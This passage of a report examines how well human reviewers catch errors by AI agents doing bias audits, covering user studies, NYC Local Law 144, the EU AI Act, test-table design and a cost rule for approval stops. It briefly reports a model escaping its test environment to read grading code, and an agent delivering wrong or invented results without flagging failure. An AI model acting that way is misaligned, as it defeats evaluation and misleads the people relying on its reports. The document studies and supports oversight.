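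The participants made 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error. They noticed a possible problem in 34 checks, so they suspected nothing in at least 5 of the 39 faulty analyses. The true number is probably higher, since they may have flagged some correct analyses. They had good reason to be wary, because the tutorial had just shown them a mistake by the same tool.

In 41 of the 52 checks, participants started by following the tool's own procedure, which can lead them to miss errors. One analyst used the tool's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched that expectation.

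The study is from 2023 and covers filtering and counting, not fairness. Today's agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a reviewer still has to find the ones that remain. The later studies below suggest three reasons why reviewers miss them.

### Reviewers who do not know the data

Some errors are invisible to anyone who doesn't know how the table was put together. *Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* (Saveliev, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from medicine. In one table, the column to predict is "Event Status", and two other columns, "Event Category" and "Alive Status", largely reveal its value. If an assistant keeps them as inputs, the model has excellent accuracy but is useless. In another table, each patient appears several times, and the assistant fails to identify "ID" as a patient identifier and uses it as a predictor.

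A lender's table could easily have the same problem. If the "account status" column records what happened after the loan was made, it will predict creditworthiness almost perfectly, and any loan officer could explain why.

Saveliev and colleagues built CliMB-DC to involve domain experts in preparing data. One agent plans the preparation and revises the plan as problems appear, and another carries out each step. A clinician who cannot program can comment in ordinary language, and the planning agent takes the comments into account. They report that CliMB-DC significantly outperformed existing assistants on healthcare data. But it also has specialised cleaning tools and a new planning method, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed to the improvement.

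*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, examined supervision without an expert. It tested a program that monitors a data-science agent, summarises its steps and attaches warnings to suspicious ones. Fifteen people, split into three groups of five, each supervised two prediction tasks, with the agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. One group saw raw logs, another saw summaries with warnings, and the third used the full MUSE program, which also offers ready-made repairs.

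| | Raw logs | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the result | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Warnings shown | none | 39 | 36 |
| Average number of warnings fixed | – | 0.8 | 2.8 |

If the last row is per participant, each MUSE user fixed about 14 of 36 warnings. Of all warnings in the study, 56% concerned unverified assumptions about the table's columns. Warnings about the meaning of the data led to two revisions and one question. Warnings about method, such as testing a model on a single split of the data, led to seven revisions, although single-split warnings were only 12% of the total. Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that people act when a fix is obvious and tend to leave a warning alone when it requires domain knowledge.

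With only five people per group, the numbers are uncertain. Still, the pattern is worrying for bias audits, because their most damaging errors are the kind that reviewers neglected. For example, a reviewer can't resolve the warning "This column may not record sex" by clicking a button.

The confidence row deserves a look too. People with raw logs felt surer than people with summaries, although they failed far more often.

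### Reviewers who do not know the measures

A loan officer may know the data well and still not know what equal opportunity difference means. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers on a dashboard called FairAware. The dashboard shows four fairness measures for a program that suggests vacancies to candidates, plus an overall score whose weights users can set.

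When asked to pick an attribute and name the group that fared worst, 42 of the 70 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. The median result on a test of how the measures and the score work was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after.

People who found the right group understood the measures no better than those who missed it, but they had spent longer on the task and were somewhat younger. The dashboard colours bad scores red, so a user can point to the worst group without knowing what the score measures. Being able to do this is of little use when the user has to decide whether to accept a measure proposed by an agent.

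An organisation also can't find good reviewers by asking who feels competent. Participants' own ratings of how well they understood the tool correlated only weakly with their test results (0.26), but strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). The HR employees did no better than the job seekers.

These measures are easy to get backwards. Verheyden and colleagues write at one point that a high impact ratio indicates an unfair algorithm, but by their own definition values below 0.8 are suspicious.

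### Reviewers who accept a plausible default

Reviewers' knowledge helps only if they use it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and day tickets for a family. Ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three of the six users noticed.

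Checking the price of a ticket takes no special training, yet participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. An audit agent might report that it loaded the table, removed incomplete rows and compared approval rates by sex. Those steps would look reasonable too, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the report that the removed rows belonged to women whom the lender had refused.

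*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how often people follow a model's suggestion, using 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers. Of these, 77% adopted the model's suggestion when it was right, and 61% did when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the correct answer 28.9% of the time. These questions were hard, and many of the choices in an audit are easier. But the result shows that an override rate alone is a poor measure of review quality, because reviewers who correctly reject a model's answer may replace it with another wrong one.

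### Overseers who knew the system was biased

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran by far the largest experiment on people who supervise a discriminatory system. The experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan's proceeds to pay back.

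The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" kind used neither. Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of these professionals, 460 had no advice, 474 were given grades from a fair model and 477 were given grades from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they had chosen performed.

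The instructions warned participants in the generic group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as much as the other group followed the fair system.

| Advice | Gender favoured in the choices | Nationality favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | Women | German |
| Fair model | Neither | German |
| Generic model | Men | German |

The professionals only partly followed the model. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant about 55% of the time. This weak influence was still enough to reverse the gender gap. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally with and without a model. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

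The percentages from this experiment will not carry over to audit agents, because their reviewers judge columns and measures instead of people, and read arguments instead of grades. The warning would probably be just as useless in an audit. A line at the top of an audit report that says "AI-generated, please check" is a weaker instruction than the experiment's warning, so there is no reason to expect it to work better.

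Thirteen participants also gave interviews. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A lender's employee is in much the same position when reviewing an audit that found a small gap, the result the lender would prefer.

### The D-BIAS user study

Ghai and Mueller's *D-BIAS* (2022) is an interactive tool that gives people more control than a yes-or-no choice. It draws a network of arrows from causes to effects in a table. The user corrects the arrows, then deletes or weakens those that seem unfair, and the tool generates a new dataset with those influences removed or weakened.

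In a worked example on 3,000 people from the Adult dataset, the software drew an arrow from marital status to gender. Marriage doesn't determine anybody's sex, so the user turned the arrow round. The user then deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and working hours. The gap between men and women with high incomes fell from 19 to 6 percentage points. A model trained on the new data was 75% accurate, down from 82%, and predicting a low income for everybody would have scored about the same. (Its F1 score of 0.63 shows that it did still pick out high earners.)

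Ten people, eight of them graduate students, compared D-BIAS with a simpler tool that removed bias at the press of a button. They rated D-BIAS better on trust, accountability and how well they understood the result, but worse on ease of use and mental effort.

The study shows that people like having a say and find it tiring. It cannot show that human control made the data fairer, because the push-button tool contained no real algorithm. The tool displayed the best results that D-BIAS could reach, so that participants would compare only the experience. *MUSE* and FairAware suggest that people's feeling of control is weak evidence that their decisions are right.

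### The case for less review

The simplest argument against human review at every step is the time it takes. An audit that needs a loan officer, a statistician and a lawyer at each step will rarely be done. In FairAware, time separated success from failure, and 22 of the 70 participants still felt overwhelmed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier work in which people took longer to verify a system's output than they would have taken to do the task themselves.

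Experts are also scarce, and overloading them can make their reviews less reliable. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated disaster triage with GPT-4o mini in every role, including independent auditor. The auditor missed 18.4% of biased outcomes under a normal load and 43.8% when overloaded. A language model's lapses have different causes from a person's, but a human reviewer with forty approvals in the queue would probably read the last less carefully than the first.

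Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without a technical background chose fairness measures for individual columns. Eight people each used two different measures, ten used three, and two used four. Their favourite was counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision stay the same if the person belonged to another group. Testing this by changing only the sex column can miss a disparity, as with working hours in the loan table.

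Finally, the Joint Research Centre found that reviewers have biases too. *D-BIAS* shows that a prejudiced user could make a dataset more biased. Its developers widened the income gap from 19 to 37 points by strengthening two arrows instead of deleting them.

All of this is true, but none of it is a reason to leave an agent unattended. Agents' results also vary between runs and with the wording of their instructions, and a written specification makes both people and agents more consistent. To address both prejudice and cost, a second person can review only the overrides instead of repeating the whole audit.

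The best evidence that it is worth stopping agents for human approval at a few well-chosen points comes from social science. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete research projects with four datasets. The agents worked alone in 100 runs, 72 of which had at least one critical failure. In another 100, fixed code built the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Only 16 of these runs had a critical failure.

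That comparison changes two things at once, the fixed code and the human approvals. A further 80 runs suggest that each helped, though the evidence on how they combine is only exploratory. The 16% may also understate how often the system fails. The strategy was not credible in 35% of the supervised runs, more than the share counted as failures, probably because a run that a person stopped did not count as one. Stopping a bad analysis is useful, but the lender would still not have its audit. Zhu, Wang and Zhang did not record how long the reviewers took or how often they disagreed, so the experiment does not show how diligent a reviewer has to be.

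Even so, three approvals per project is far fewer than one per step. Under the paper's mathematical model, a step should have no separate approval when the agent has few candidate answers to choose from and general supervision is more productive than a dedicated stop. Converting a column's format meets both conditions, but choosing the target does not.

### Designs that help, and by how much

**Alternatives side by side.** In *MUSE*, a user who objected to the deletion of incomplete rows got three possible repairs to choose from, and this group fixed more than three times as many warnings. A list of options is not enough by itself, given that people who saw a model's top two answers still mostly went along with its mistakes. It helps if each option comes with its consequences. For the 20 women in the loan table who left their income blank, all of whom the lender refused, an agent could show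 this:

| What to do with the blanks | Women counted | Approval gap | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rows | 80 | 0.125 | Blanks have nothing to do with refusals |
| Fill in an average income | 100 | 0.20 | These women earn about the average |
| Add a category "not stated" | 100 | 0.20 | A blank may carry information |

A reviewer with no training in statistics can see that the first option makes the lender look better, but may choose it for that reason. For choices that should not depend on the result, such as the fairness measure, the agent should show the reasons for each option but not the resulting gaps.

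**Reasons and evidence for each proposal.** Gu, Shang and colleagues saw participants spot errors faster when the tool had stated its assumptions, for instance that a column headed "2021" held a hotel's rank in that year. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea more directly. Participants judged finished answers with the help of a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, or a list of requirements and assumptions:

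| | Correct verdicts, all answers | Correct verdicts, wrong answers only | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 63% | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 77% | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each design came with different questions, so part of the difference may be luck. In the last of the three studies, people found errors faster with a polished version of the list than with the agent's ordinary display, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Stated assumptions therefore save time but can't be relied on for much else. The list also omits any assumption the agent failed to identify.

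A reviewer who writes down "approved means a good outcome for the applicant" before seeing the agent's answer is harder to mislead. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* had some participants answer parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. They did not show the same sign of overreliance, but they also lost the benefit of good advice. Their accuracy was 25 points lower than that of people who saw the model's top two answers when the model was right, and not significantly different when it was wrong.

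This design therefore suits only choices that the reviewer knows more about than the agent does. These include the purpose of the system, which target value counts as the good outcome, and what a blank cell means, but not how to translate a German column heading.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang use a related safeguard, in which people commit to the question and the strategy before any results exist. Fixing the bias measure and its limit in advance would keep a lender from switching to more favorable ones later.

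Verheyden and colleagues suggest putting short quiz questions inside the tool. An audit agent could ask whether the impact ratio would rise or fall if the lender approved more women and the same number of men. On the loan table, it would rise. A reviewer who gets this wrong needs an explanation before approving a measure.

A log of overrides should record the agent's proposal, the evidence it showed, the reviewer's decision and reason, and the time taken. It must also include acceptances, because otherwise nobody can see that a reviewer approved thirty proposals in two minutes. In the Joint Research Centre's study, participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and the experts proposed that someone should oversee the overrides. It is also useful to rerun the audit with every override undone, and to investigate why if each override shrank the gap.

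### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

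The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgment. They exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

The rules also settle several of an audit's choices in advance. The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two, which leaves an agent less to get wrong. But as *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, these audits measure only one kind of bias, disparate impact, for a narrow set of groups. An audit can satisfy the law without examining age, disability or error rates. The city requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum, at 0.8 or any other value.

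In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies as the department and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inadequate reviews of the bias audits among the shortcomings and note that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

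Here, too, a human reviewer at the end of the process missed nearly everything that a second review found. So far, an employer with a careless audit has run little risk of the city noticing, whether a person or an LLM agent wrote it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Those duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas gives the new dates:

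| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, in fields such as employment, education and essential services | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Built into products under EU safety law | – | August 2, 2028 |

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, recognise when something is wrong, and disregard or override its output. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It is less clear whether an unfair result counts as something wrong. *Better Together*, a legal analysis, says that the anomalies overseers must respond to "potentially" include unfairness.

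The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment with 1,411 professionals that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't specify how to test competence. Verheyden and colleagues argue that a confident user who has skimmed a dashboard once does not meet the requirement. Their reading is reasonable, but it does not come from a regulator.

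Orrick notes that the wider legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias is already in force. A lender can therefore rely on it well before the oversight duties begin, within the limits that apply to mitigation.

### Audits that an agent carries out

Both sets of rules are written for a human auditor or overseer and barely cover that person's tools. In New York, an employer that runs an audit agent on its own hiring software does not have an independent audit, however good the agent is. It is less clear whether the audit qualifies if an outside auditor runs the same agent and signs the report. The rules cover the auditor's ties to the employer and the vendor, but they do not specify how much of the agent's work the auditor must check, or what happens if the vendor of the hiring software also supplied the agent.

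In the EU, the human oversight requirement applies to the system that assesses applicants. An audit agent that only examines that system's decisions would probably not be high-risk itself, so Article 14 would not require anyone to supervise it. Its mistakes could still end up in the file the human overseer relies on. If the agent measured the wrong column and its report is the overseer's only evidence of bias, the overseer has the power to override the credit model but no reason to do so.

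A more immediate problem is that most audit agents run on another company's language model, so an agent that prints a few rows to see what a column contains sends that company any sensitive data in them. The original text of the Act let developers use special categories of data to correct bias only if no other party received or had access to it. A European lender should ask a lawyer whether that condition applies to its audit and whether a request to an outside model breaks it. The lender can largely avoid the question by keeping the ethnicity column on its own computers, where ordinary code calculates the approval rates and gives the agent only the totals for groups large enough that nobody in them is identifiable.

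## Testing an audit agent and deciding how much review it needs

How much review an agent needs depends on how often it makes mistakes. A lender cannot learn that rate for its own data from published benchmarks, but can measure the rate by running the agent on tables for which the lender already knows the right answers.

### Why success on well-known tables proves little

An agent may already have learned from published papers which columns are usually treated as sensitive in Adult and COMPAS, the obvious tables to test on. The BiasInspector benchmark of Li, Ma and colleagues uses both.

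Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized popular tables in *Elephants Never Forget*. They gave the models some rows of a file and asked for the next ones verbatim. Both models could continue the opening rows of the Adult dataset but not rows from random positions in the file. Both could also give its column names and typical values. GPT-4 could reproduce the whole of Iris, a small table of flower measurements.

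Memory of this kind can inflate a score. When Bordt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, its accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.82 after they altered names, ID numbers and a few irrelevant digits. Similar changes to the Adult dataset made no difference (0.81 both times), so remembered rows probably contribute little to accuracy on that dataset. But an audit agent that recognises the file can recall which columns researchers treat as sensitive, even if it remembers none of the rows.

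Later work found traces of Adult in smaller models too. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) hid a fifth of the columns in a row and asked models to choose among five possible sets of values. All six models in the published list did better than random guessing on Adult. This is weak evidence that they had seen the dataset, because a model can fill in some missing values from general knowledge, such as the fact that husbands are men. Silvestri and colleagues did not measure how much such knowledge raises scores. Neither they nor Bordt and colleagues tested COMPAS, but so many papers discuss it that language models' training data very likely includes descriptions of its columns.

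A model's familiarity with the names in a table can affect its repairs even when it has not memorised the table. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a table of films in which some entries held a range of years instead of a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 91% of these entries when the films had their real names and 18% when the researchers replaced the names with invented ones, although the years were unchanged. Choosing the middle year of the range would have been right in 167 of 190 cases. In a separate test, the researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark's rows.

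The models also overwrote correct entries. When Yang and colleagues assigned a new director to a well-known film, commercial models restored the real one in 68% to 100% of cases. Instructing the models to rely on the table lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%. An audit agent could wrongly change a lender's unusual but accurate record because it conflicts with patterns the model learned in training.

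Published evaluations rarely check for prior knowledge. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) identified only one paper on language models for tables that explicitly addressed the problem. An easy check is to ask the agent for the same conclusions without giving it the data. In *NIBench* (2026), a test of agents on brain-imaging research, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 59.3% of scientific claims correctly without data and 73.1% with it. The second figure alone would overstate how much the agent learned from the data.

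### Building the test tables

A private table with a planted disparity avoids most of this. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable procedure. One program plants a pattern in a real table, a second confirms that the pattern is detectable, and a third computes the correct answer. The second program is necessary because other patterns in the data can hide the planted one.

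Suppose the lender takes 2,000 past applicants, half of them women, and removes columns such as title or first name that would contradict a changed sex entry. It then shuffles the sex column at random, which breaks the link between sex and every other column. The approval gap between men and women will still rarely be exactly zero. At an approval rate of 40%, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the lender should swap entries in the sex column until each sex has 400 approvals. Turning 100 randomly chosen approvals of women into refusals then produces a gap of exactly 0.10. If the lender instead takes all 100 from women over 50, the disparity is concentrated in a group defined by both sex and age, and a comparison by sex alone would understate it.

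From this base it can build the whole set:

| Test table | How to build it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted gap | Refuse 50, 100 or 200 of the approved women | Report 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 |
| No gap | Leave both groups at 400 approvals | Report no disparity by sex |
| Renamed and shuffled columns | "Sex" becomes "c07" with codes 1 and 2, and a code book explains it | Reach the same result as before |
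| The same without the code book | Remove the explanation | Ask what "c07" holds |
| Misleading name | "Age" holds the age of the account, "yob" the year of birth | Build age groups from "yob" |
| Tempting target | Two plausible outcome columns and a vague request | Ask which outcome matters |
| Tiny group | Add a category with eight people | Report the count and draw no conclusion |

An agent can easily fail the test on the table without a gap. If it makes 20 independent comparisons and flags every result significant at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

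Richter and colleagues renamed and shuffled the columns of their skin cancer data so that agents could not rely on memorised solutions. An organisation should run the agent on both the original and altered versions and compare the results. The test set also needs a table with a misleading heading, because relying on headings is a fault only when they are inaccurate.

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) provide a ready design in *Ambig-DS* for testing whether an agent chooses a tempting but wrong target. In 51 prediction tasks, they gave the true target a neutral name and added a decoy column with the same distribution of values, tuned to be about as predictable as the true target. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the decoy in 39% to 63% of tasks.

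Nothing distinguished the two columns, so a random choice would have been wrong half the time. The agents' real failure was that they flagged doubt in at most 4% of their final answers. When each agent could ask one question before starting, wrong choices fell to between 2% and 24%. Whether an agent asks depends heavily on its instructions and on what is missing. In tasks that left out the measure of success instead of the target, GPT-5.4 never asked when its prompt discouraged needless questions.

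The test requests should be worded like the ones staff will write. On questions about how columns affect an outcome, the models that Jia and colleagues tested got 51.0% right when the question used statistical terms and 32.8% when it described a business concern. Giving the models precomputed statistics and fitted effects raised these scores to 70.8% and 65.1% and narrowed the gap, so a lender may get better audits if ordinary code calculates those values and supplies them to the agent.

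An audit agent needs to be tested several times on each table. If it makes a certain mistake one time in ten, seven runs will reveal the mistake about half the time, and 20 runs 88% of the time. Even 20 runs without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. Running the agent five times on each of ten tables is more informative than running it 50 times on one table.

The test answers must be stored where the agent cannot reach them. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that, during development of a test of business data analysis, one model escaped a poorly isolated test environment and read the grading code.

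### What to count

A single overall score would let a well-written report make up for a missing sensitive attribute. The lender should therefore record the errors at each choice separately:

| Choice | What to count |
|---|---|
| Cleaning | Rows dropped and values changed without a reason |
| Sensitive attributes | Those the agent missed and, separately, those it proposed needlessly |
| Target | Right, wrong, or referred to a person, and whether that was necessary |
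| Favourable label | Reversals |
| Fairness measure | Departures from the approved measure, and results that separate code cannot reproduce |
| Inputs and method | Excluded columns that the model still uses |
| Report | Figures without support in the logs, and conclusions stronger than the figures |

The last row needs the most work. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent called DS-STAR scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure. Some of these results were based on invented or unsupported data. A tester can find such cases by requiring the agent to attach a log entry to each figure, then using ordinary code to compare each figure with its entry.

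A matching log entry shows that a calculation took place, but not that it was the right one. Yan and colleagues built a system that records the inputs and results of each operation and rejects operations that conflict with the data. Errors in transforming data affected 3.7% of its delivered results, compared with 12.4% for DS-STAR. The difference was smaller for errors in choosing which data to use, at 15.6% compared with 17.6%. Automatic checks can therefore handle much of the mechanical checking, but a person still has to review which data the agent selected.

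An agent can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct figures. In *NIBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 made 18 judgments that were too certain and 11 that were too cautious, and the errors arose after the agents had obtained reproducible numbers. The tiny-group table will show whether an audit agent makes the same kind of error.

### Five choices in a row

A good success rate at each choice can still leave many faulty audits. Suppose an agent makes five independent choices and gets each one right 90% of the time. The share of audits with no error is then 0.90⁵, or 59%. Review changes this as follows:

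| Review | Each choice right after review | Audits with no error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| Catches half the errors | 95% | 77% |
| Catches nine in ten | 99% | 95% |
| Perfect on the first two choices only | 100%, then 90% | 73% |
| Nine in ten on the first two, half on the rest | 99%, then 95% | 84% |

Expecting reviewers to catch nine in ten errors is optimistic, given how often reviewers in the studies above accepted plausible mistakes. The table also assumes that reviewers never override a correct choice. If a reviewer catches half the errors but wrongly overrides 5% of the correct choices, each choice ends up right 90.5% of the time, only 61% of audits are error-free, and almost all the benefit of review is lost.

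Agents do worse on longer analyses. The tasks in *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) require an average of 23.5 separate skills. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of applying each skill correctly, it would complete about 8% of the tasks without error.

Errors are rarely independent. With five choices that are each right 90% of the time, the share of error-free audits could range from 50%, if no two errors ever fall in the same audit, to 90%, if they always occur together. Errors are likely to cluster because some tables are harder than others. Suppose the agent gets each choice right 97.5% of the time on four tables in five, and 60% of the time on the fifth. The average is still 90%, but 72% of all audits are now error-free, compared with only 8% of audits on the hard tables. An organisation that can recognise its hard tables, perhaps by their cryptic headings or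 missing code books, should review those first.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. This doesn't change the 59% if the 90% at each choice is how often the agent is right when all its earlier choices were right. But it makes the faulty audits worse and distorts the test results. An agent may seem bad at choosing a fairness measure only because it picked the wrong target earlier. The lender should therefore test each choice twice, once with the agent's own earlier results and once with correct ones.

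Reviewers' mistakes can overlap as well. Suppose that half of the agent's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. One reviewer then catches half the errors, which gives the 77% in the table. A second reviewer with the same catch rates raises the figure only to 81%, because most of the remaining errors are subtle. It would rise to 88% if the second reviewer caught half of them. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a loan officer working after a statistician, would probably add more.

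### A rule for placing the stops

Whether a stop is worth its cost depends on what an error would cost, how likely later steps are to reveal it, and how much work it would spoil. These can go into one inequality. The agent should stop for a person if

p × r × [(1 − s) × C + s × W] > k

where

- *p* is the chance that the agent gets this choice wrong, taken from the tests;
- *r* is the share of those errors that a reviewer would correct at this point, after allowing for good choices spoiled;
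- *s* is the share that somebody would notice later anyway;
- *C* is the cost of an error that nobody notices, including the harm to applicants;
- *W* is the cost of redoing the work if somebody notices later;
- *k* is the cost of the stop.

An employer that leaves the harm to applicants out of *C* will review too little, because the applicants bear most of it.

A low value of *s* often matters most. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) warns of errors that surface long after the step that caused them. A missing sensitive attribute or a wrong target may never surface, but a wrongly formatted date usually makes a later calculation fail.

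People should also explain the purpose of what the agent is analyzing early on. One family of tasks in *Argo-Bench* required agents to cut a food delivery company's budget for courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra used a careful statistical method but overlooked that the bonuses existed to avoid higher pay at busy times, and its plan lost money. When Tomitsuka and colleagues explained this purpose and mentioned that the company had randomly withheld some bonuses, the average score across models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100.

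### A training course and a hiring tool

Suppose a company wants to know whether women and men had an equal chance of a place on a voluntary spreadsheet course. A wrong answer might cost $2,000 in wasted effort and unfair allocation. The same company also audits software that screens job applicants, where a hidden error might cost $500,000. With *p* at 10% and *r* at 50%, and invented but plausible values for the rest, a stop is worth:

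| Choice | Noticed later anyway | Course | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10% | $92 | $22,500 |
| What blanks mean | 50% | $55 | $12,600 |
| File and number formats | 90% | $15 | $2,600 |

(Redoing the work costs $400, $200 and $100 for the course, and 20 times as much for the hiring audit.)

If each stop costs $40 of a manager's time, it is worth stopping the course audit to ask about the target and the blanks, but not about formats. The agent can ask about both, and about which groups to compare, in one stop before it calculates anything. Ordinary code can check the formats, and the manager can read the final report and trace two or three figures to the log. This light review would no longer be enough if the company later used the result to decide who gets promoted.

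In the hiring audit, every stop is worth far more than the $400 that a specialist's time might cost. That does not mean the company should approve every step, because *r* falls when reviewers get tired. If the additional stops lowered the share of wrong targets that reviewers correct from 50% to 40%, the company would lose about $4,500, more than it gains by having a person check formats. It would do better to spend its reviewers' attention as follows:

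1. Before the run, someone from recruitment writes down the groups, the outcome and the value that benefits an applicant. Where New York City's rules apply, they already fix the ratio to calculate.
2. After profiling, someone who knows the application records confirms what a row represents and what the blanks mean.
3. Before mitigation, a lawyer checks whether the proposed method uses applicants' sex or race.
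4. At the end, a second person recalculates the main ratios from the original file without seeing the agent's figures.

### How far older results still hold

Most of the tests of audit agents described so far used models from 2024 and 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*. In November, Anthropic (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These projects are not bias audits, but agents have probably improved at audits too.

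Yan and colleagues ran seven agent designs on the same 104 data-analysis tasks, once with GPT-4.1-mini from April 2025 and once with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. All seven scored higher with the newer model, by between 0.03 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best design reached 0.738, close to the human experts' 0.768. When the model is upgraded, an old result may therefore become much more outdated for some agent designs than for others.

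Current models still fail often when a task leaves more for them to work out. The best of the 14 models in *Argo-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of 210 tasks on a simulated company's database of 235 tables. Models are improving quickly here too. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 9.5% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 28.6%. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each model once per task at each setting. They used models available in September 2026, so Claude Fable 5.2 was not included.

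For an audit, the kind of mistake an agent makes matters more than its score. Many failed runs used sound methods on the wrong records, the wrong quantity or the wrong objective. In one task, agents had to work out how many location reports couriers' phones had sent. The phones reported every half hour when idle, but the database kept only hourly records, and 46 of 47 completed runs missed this. GPT-6 Astra noted that its count might be incomplete but submitted it anyway.

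Results about execution probably go out of date fastest. The 2025 models mishandled blanks and placeholders, or never opened the skin-tone column, but they are a poor guide to what current models do. In the test by Jia and colleagues, six models from 2026 correctly answered 83.8% of questions about data quality, but only 41.9% of those about how columns affect the outcome.

Results that depend on missing information should last longer. A better model still cannot recover sex from German Credit or learn from the loan table alone which outcome the lender cares about, although it can get better at asking. The findings about human reviewers also still apply when the model changes, but the errors left for people to catch may become rarer and harder to spot. The lender should keep its test tables private, regenerate them with new random changes, and run them again whenever the vendor replaces the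 model.
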